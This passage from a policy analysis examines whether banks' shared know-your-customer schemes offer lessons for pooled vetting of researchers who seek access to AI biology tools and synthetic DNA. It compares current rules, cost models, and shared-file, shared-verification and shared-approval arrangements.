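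Lawmakers have proposed firmer rules. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules for synthesis companies. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with duties for companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern, but it has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Both measures may have advanced during 2026, so their current status needs to be checked in official records.

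| Rule or standard | Who would follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions, export controls and pathogen rules | Anyone who supplies the people or materials they cover | Binding |
| US health department guidance, 2023 | Synthesis companies, equipment makers and their customers | Voluntary |
| US screening framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal funding, and their suppliers | Ordered to be revised or replaced in May 2025 |
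| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Synthesis companies in the US | Bill introduced in early 2026 |
| UK screening guidance, 2024 | Synthesis companies and their customers | Voluntary when published |
| EU Biotech Act | Companies that supply synthetic DNA of concern in the EU | Proposed in December 2025 |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium protocol | Member companies | Voluntary, but expected of members |

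The British guidance recommends that suppliers know their customers as well as screen their sequences, and it advises customers on choosing a supplier. If the virologist worked in Edinburgh, she might therefore face similar questions to those in the United States, even though no general screening law would require the company to ask them.

AI access programmes rest mainly on contracts and company policy. OpenAI can end the virologist's access under the terms her university accepted, without showing that she has broken a law. This gives the company more freedom than a bank has under KYC rules, but leaves her less certain about what she must prove. OpenAI warns applicants that a new application does not guarantee approval.

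### Which checks recur

| Check | Who asks for it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | OpenAI and synthesis companies | Little, unless she changes her name |
| University affiliation | OpenAI, Anthropic and synthesis companies | Nothing until she changes jobs |
| Authority to apply for the institution | OpenAI | The institution may authorise one application but not another |
| Biosafety oversight | OpenAI in its special access programme, and synthesis companies for some orders | The committee stays the same, but each approval covers particular work |
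| Computer security and control of insiders | OpenAI | The required level may depend on the model |
| Purpose of the project | OpenAI, Anthropic for research credits, and synthesis companies for some orders | Every new project needs a new answer |
| Biological sequence | Biohub for restricted sequences, and synthesis companies for each order | Every new design may need another check |
| Continuing use | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each provider sees only the activity on its own service |

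Of the details providers check, identity and affiliation come up most often and change least. Proof of biosafety oversight is harder to share because a provider has to know which work the committee approved. A certificate for work on a cattle vaccine would be poor evidence of oversight for an unrelated project on a human virus.

Sharing only the stable facts may not save much time. Suppose the virologist applies for OpenAI's Academic Plan and Biodefense Program, Anthropic's team plan and verification programme, access to Biohub's restricted sequences, and an account with a synthesis company. If each of the six applications takes three hours, including one hour on identity and affiliation, she spends 18 hours. A shared check that all six accepted would save her five hours, a little over a quarter of her time. She would still spend one hour on the shared check and 12 on questions specific to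 each application.

A shared check could help more when a researcher moves to another university. Today she would have to tell each provider, arrange new approval for her lab and open new accounts where necessary. If she forgot to tell one, that provider might continue to treat her old university as responsible for her. With a shared check, a single notice that her affiliation had ended could prompt them all to check her again, though the notice alone should not imply that she had done anything wrong.

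### Schemes that already share part of the work

The existing scheme closest to pooled researcher vetting is probably the exemption certificate developed by SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that provides free screening software to synthesis companies. The software normally flags an order if it matches a sequence of concern, but a certificate lets a researcher show that a responsible authority, such as her institution's biosafety officer, has approved her work with particular sequences.

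Suppose the virologist regularly orders a gene from a regulated animal virus. If she had a certificate covering that gene, she would not have to justify each order from scratch. Another synthesis company that used SecureDNA could check the same certificate. If she ordered a gene the certificate did not cover, ordinary screening would still apply.

The certificate therefore shows a specific permission and who gave it. It does not certify that the virologist is trustworthy in general, and a synthesis company can still refuse her order. Its value depends on the biosafety officer knowing what the virologist is working on and withdrawing the permission when the project ends. OpenAI's published requirements do not mention these certificates, and an AI developer would learn little from a permission to order one gene about whether to give her a more capable model.

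The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based organisation launched in 2024, maintains the Common Mechanism, free software that synthesis companies can use to screen sequences. It also works on shared methods for customer screening. This work could help a small company that cannot afford to develop its own system. But two companies that use the same software still have to check the virologist separately unless they agree to share the result.

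Genomics has a broader example of shared researcher credentials. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards group, developed a digital "passport" that can carry statements about a researcher's affiliation, status and permission to use particular data. A university can confirm that a researcher works there, while a data-access committee confirms that she may see a set of patient records. A database can accept the university's statement without accepting the committee's. Because the passport was designed to control access to sensitive human data, it does not cover model developers' concerns about pathogens or AI misuse.

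The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a way for synthesis companies to share data that could help them identify fraudulent or malicious customers. This could stop a buyer refused by one company from ordering from another. But it would carry the same risk as banks sharing suspicions, because an honest customer refused by one company over incomplete paperwork could then be refused by others.

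## Which banking lessons apply to pooled researcher vetting

The first proposals to copy banks' customer checks in AI applied to companies that rent out computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train one of the most capable AI models. Banks already collect much of the information on their list, such as proof of incorporation and the customer's directors, beneficial owners and purpose. Providers would also watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose and report high-risk customers to the government.

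Egan and Heim took two warnings from banking history. American banks often neglected their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also learned to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could do the same by dividing a project among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the cloud companies to share information, though antitrust law might restrict sharing between competitors.

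*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would legally require cloud companies to verify their customers and have regulators inspect the companies' records. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described customer verification by cloud and computing providers as inconsistent.

Other proposals apply the check to users of a finished model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for this because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, so a model with no information about who is asking will refuse some honest users and help some malicious ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that the developer, or a third party acting for it, verify the legal status, security practices and key staff of cyberdefense companies that apply for access.

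In biology, *Know Your Scientist* would have each developer keep a list of institutions whose vetting it trusted. Carter's framework sets stricter checks for riskier tools. Two other proposals come closer to a KYC utility. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, calls for a credential that a researcher could earn once and use at both DNA synthesis companies and AI platforms. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on such a system, wrote the essay. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a prototype of a similar credential, built at a weekend hackathon.

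Most of these proposals borrow the check a bank makes on its own customer. Banks' attempts to share these checks are more relevant to the credentials that IFP and Chew propose, though neither proposal discusses those attempts. The attempts suggest five lessons.

### Share verified facts before approvals

India's registry, Swift's registry, Invidem and Kube all shared facts about customers and left each bank to judge the risk. A scheme for vetting researchers could start the same way, by sharing each researcher's identity and current employer.

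Carter's framework gives a further reason to leave approvals until later. It sorts biological tools into four risk levels and sets looser requirements for using a tool on the developer's servers than for downloading it. At the third level, online users must be identifiable and have a legitimate affiliation, and people who want to download the whole model must also have a reason to need it. An approval for online use is therefore little help to a second developer deciding whether to let the same person download a different tool.

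A sceptic could reply that identity and employer are the easy things to verify. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists shared credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to special access for researchers. The sceptic could also point out that Invidem closed even though it stuck to facts.

But a provider needs the facts before it can investigate anything else. In an example from *Know Your Scientist*, a researcher developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer confirms her purpose and lets her continue. The same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review. The provider can tell these cases apart only if it knows who the researchers are and what they said they were doing. Invidem's closure is a harder objection to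 answer, because a check limited to facts may save providers too little money to cover its cost.

### Decide who answers for a bad check

India's registry ran for more than nine years before the Reserve Bank of India addressed who was responsible for a faulty record, so careful banks had a reason to repeat the checks themselves.

AI developers have so far assigned responsibility through their own contracts. Under OpenAI's terms for biology access, the customer guarantees that its application is accurate. It must also cover third parties' claims against OpenAI if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this second obligation are exempt from it, and the virologist's state university could be one of them. The terms don't address shared verifiers, so they leave open who would be responsible if one wrongly confirmed that she worked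 there.

No contract can fully compensate for a catastrophe. A verification service with a budget of a few million a year could not pay for the damage from an epidemic, and it might not find an insurer willing to cover it. An AI developer that feared such an outcome might repeat every check, whatever the terms of the contract.

The parties could instead divide the tasks. The verifier would be responsible for examining the passport and confirming the job with the university, and the developer for granting access and monitoring what followed. *Know Your Scientist* proposes a similar split between universities and developers, with loss of access as the main penalty, so the scheme doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay damages. The penalty could still be unfair. If a university repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool, the virologist could lose access because of colleagues she had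 never met.

The paper also describes a precedent from biology, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. The Department of Justice assesses individuals' security risk, and federal law bars some people altogether. The research institution then decides who may work with the material. A shared verifier and an AI developer could divide their duties in the same way, with the verifier assessing researchers' risk and the developer deciding who gets access.

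### Agree on a short common form

The Wolfsberg questionnaire made banks' answers comparable, though correspondent banks kept asking for more information. Singapore's banks tried to design one complete process for every kind of client, which helped make their project too expensive.

Carter's framework includes most of the checks that a short common form for researchers would need. For less risky tools, it suggests checking an email address or phone number and an institutional affiliation. For riskier tools, the provider also looks at a government ID or speaks to the person by phone or video, and checks that she belongs to the scientific community, for example through her publications. For the riskiest access, it also examines funding documents or asks a colleague about the project. The first two sets of checks could go on a common form because they concern the person, but each provider would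 still have to ask about the particular project.

Synthesis companies may get a common standard sooner. IFP reports that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and IBBIS are developing a minimum set of customer checks for governments to adopt.

A common form could also spread a bias to every provider that used it. Carter found that measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Today, if one company rejects a scientist for lacking a university email address, the scientist can try another with different rules.

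The form could avoid some of this by stating what a reviewer must establish and accepting several kinds of proof. A letter and a call to the head of the laboratory might replace the email address. Chew's prototype accepts alternative evidence and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer. It handled all eight invented applicants as intended, including a laboratory in the Global South, but Chew cautions that this does not show how it would treat real applicants. More human review would make the shared service more expensive.

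### Assign updates and corrections

Indian banks could miss a customer's new address because each bank had to collect a report of changes made elsewhere. Researchers' records may go out of date even faster. If 20,000 researchers changed employers every three years on average, there would be about 6,700 moves a year. With one review a year, each wrong entry would last six months on average, so about 3,300 records, or one in six, would name a former employer at any time. If universities reported departures within a week, the number of wrong records would fall below 130.

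OpenAI expects its customers to report such changes, but a university has little reason to report quickly when an employee leaves, and its personnel office may not know which AI tools she used. With a shared service, the university would have to notify only one organisation. Chew's system would then pass on the change without anyone having to read a report. A provider checks the credential's status when the researcher presents it, and refuses the credential if the status list is unavailable or more than five minutes old.

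Fast updates also spread mistakes quickly. A clerk who entered the wrong end date for the virologist's contract could lock her out of every tool the same afternoon. Many of the Indian investors whose records the KRAs put on hold had probably done nothing wrong either.

The response should therefore depend on what has changed. If a contract ends, the service could give the researcher 30 days to show a new affiliation and let her keep low-risk tools in the meantime. Confirmed misuse would justify immediate suspension. The record would have to distinguish an ended contract from misuse, and the university would need a deadline for correcting its own errors.

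*Know Your Scientist* proposes a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that they can't move to another provider. The paper leaves appeals to whoever implements the scheme, although a mistaken entry could do the same damage as a bank's mistaken suspicion. AI developers already have a channel for some warnings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Before developers used any such channel to share researchers' names, they would need to decide who could remove a name and who had to tell the other members about the removal.

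### Secure enough users to pay the fixed costs

The cost model for banks also works for researchers. The numbers are again invented. 20,000 researchers each use four participating providers, and each provider now spends 60 a year checking each researcher. The shared service spends 100 per researcher and has fixed costs of 1.5 million. As before, r is what each provider still spends on repeat checks.

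| Millions per year | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before fixed costs | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Fixed costs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Result | Saving of 0.5 | Loss of 1.1 |

The service breaks even when r is about 16, so providers would have to give up nearly three quarters of their own checking. Even with r at 10, it would lose 0.5 million if researchers used an average of three participating providers instead of four.

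The figure of 60 may be far too high. IFP cites a study in which customer screening cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI help. At $14.04, four separate checks cost about $56, so a shared service that spent $100 per researcher would lose money even if no provider repeated any checks. At $1.18, all 80,000 checks would cost about $94,000 a year, a small fraction of the fixed costs. The shared service could automate its checks too, but it would still have to pay for its software and management.

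IFP argues that a shared credential would multiply the savings from automation. That may be right in percentage terms, but after automation there is much less money left to save. However, the study's figures may leave out parts of a fuller check, such as examining a passport or calling a university, so a pooled service for the riskiest tools might save more than these figures imply.

If providers' checks become this cheap, most of the benefit may go to researchers. Suppose each researcher spends an hour a year proving her identity and employer to each of four providers. One shared check would save her three hours, or 60,000 hours for all 20,000 researchers. At 40 an hour, that is worth 2.4 million, more than the loss in the table's second column. Providers would receive none of it, so a research funder or a foundation might have more reason to pay the fixed costs than they do.

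The service would also need providers to join. IFP says that too few synthesis companies screen after two decades of voluntary measures, partly because those that do bear a cost their competitors avoid. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The industry could still fall short of IFP's target, which is a share of providers, because a few large companies could handle most of the orders.

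A law requiring screening would not necessarily lead providers to use a shared service. The Nordic banks were legally required to check their customers throughout Invidem's existence, and they still closed it. To guarantee its use, a government would have to require providers to accept the shared service's records, as India does, and keep the exceptions narrow.

A voluntary scheme also has a security problem. IFP opposes publishing a list of the synthesis companies that screen, because an attacker could use it to find those that don't. But researchers would need to know which companies accepted their credential, so the scheme would have to publish something close to that list. A law that covered every company in a country would reveal much less.

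The choice of operator could also affect how many researchers sign up. Carter's interviewees warned that some foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. One said scientists might withhold identifying information for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

### How researchers differ from bank customers

Banks have a detailed legal duty to check customers, while many AI providers do so by choice. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate and test them and to report incidents, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, but these duties mainly concern the model. American rules for DNA synthesis began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and have been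 unsettled since a 2025 executive order.

A shared check would be easier to start for researcher vetting than for banking, because several AI developers could agree to accept it without asking a banking-style supervisor. They could abandon it just as easily, and they would have no official guidance on when it was reasonable to rely on it.

There are far fewer providers than banks. IFP counts roughly 200 gene synthesis companies worldwide, while Swift counts 7,000 banks with correspondent relationships. A small group can agree on a form more easily, but it has fewer researchers over whom to spread the fixed costs. It may also face more serious antitrust questions. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted some sharing of cybersecurity threat information between companies. A joint decision by the leading AI developers to refuse a researcher would probably be harder to defend, because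 she might have no alternative.

When researchers change employers often, stored records become less reliable, but sharing each update becomes more valuable. Changes of project are a reason to keep decisions separate, because a university can confirm that a virologist still works there without knowing that she has moved from cattle viruses to human ones.

Intent also matters more in vetting researchers than in much of banking. A money launderer often needs to hide who owns the money, so identifying the real owner can expose the scheme. A dangerous researcher, however, can apply under her own name from a real laboratory. *Know Your Scientist* acknowledges that no access system fully solves this problem and that a government could set up a front institution. A shared identity check would therefore stop less of the threat than it does in banking, and providers would have to rely more on monitoring.

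Pooling could help detect suspicious work that someone spreads across several providers, much as some bank customers split their transactions. IFP expects a central credential system to reveal such patterns. But the system would need to collect information about what researchers do at each provider, which is more sensitive than a record of where they work.

The potential harm from one wrongful approval is also much greater, so the case for repeating some checks is stronger. If a second check costs 60 and has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a harm of 1 billion, it prevents 1,000 of harm on average. Providers could reserve second checks for the most dangerous tools. If 1,000 of the 20,000 researchers needed them at all four providers, the extra cost would be 240,000 a year, about half of the saving in the table's first column. The second check should use different evidence, such as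 a conversation with someone who knows the project.

Finally, anyone can download some AI models and run them out of reach of any customer check, which isn't possible with a bank's services.

### Three arrangements for the virologist

The virologist's six applications would take her 18 hours if she made them separately. The table compares three ways to pool them. The times are illustrative.

| | Shared file | Shared verification | Shared approval |
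|---|---|---|---|
| What each provider receives | Her documents and answers | Confirmation of her identity and employer | A decision that she may use a class of tools |
| Her time | 14.5 hours | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| Who checks her passport and job | Every provider | The shared service | The shared service |
| Who judges her project | Every provider | Every provider | The shared service |
| Effect of a wrong decision | Usually limited to one provider | A false identity or job could pass at all six | She gains or loses access to all six |

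A shared file saves the researcher almost as much time as shared verification does. The difference matters more to the six providers, who each still have to call her university if they share only the file.

Shared approval saves the most time, but its effect on security depends on how many providers an attacker needs access to. If each reviewer wrongly approves one in 100 malicious applicants, and reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, an attacker who applies separately to six providers has about a 6% chance of getting into at least one. With a single shared approval of the same quality, the chance is 1%. If access to any one provider is enough to cause harm, the shared approval is safer, because the attacker gets one attempt instead of six.

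The result reverses if the attacker needs both a particular AI model and a particular synthesis company. Two separate reviewers would both approve the attacker once in 10,000 attempts, compared with once in 100 for one shared reviewer. *Know Your Scientist* points out that an AI-generated design must become physical DNA before it poses a physical risk. This gives synthesis companies a good reason to make their own decisions, even if they and the AI developers accept the same proof of identity.

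Shared verification is therefore the most promising of the three to try first. OpenAI would still have to decide which tier suited the virologist's vaccine project, and Anthropic would have to decide whether she needed Mythos or could use the general model. Biohub would decide whether to give her access to its restricted sequences, and the synthesis company would screen every gene she ordered. Even with a shared approval, each would monitor its own service and decide when to suspend her access.

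Each provider would also have to ask the researcher about her work. Chew's credential shows a provider her pseudonym, approved scope, expiry date and current status, but not her application. This protects her unpublished plans, but a provider that relied on the credential alone might not notice when her requests no longer matched the project she had described.
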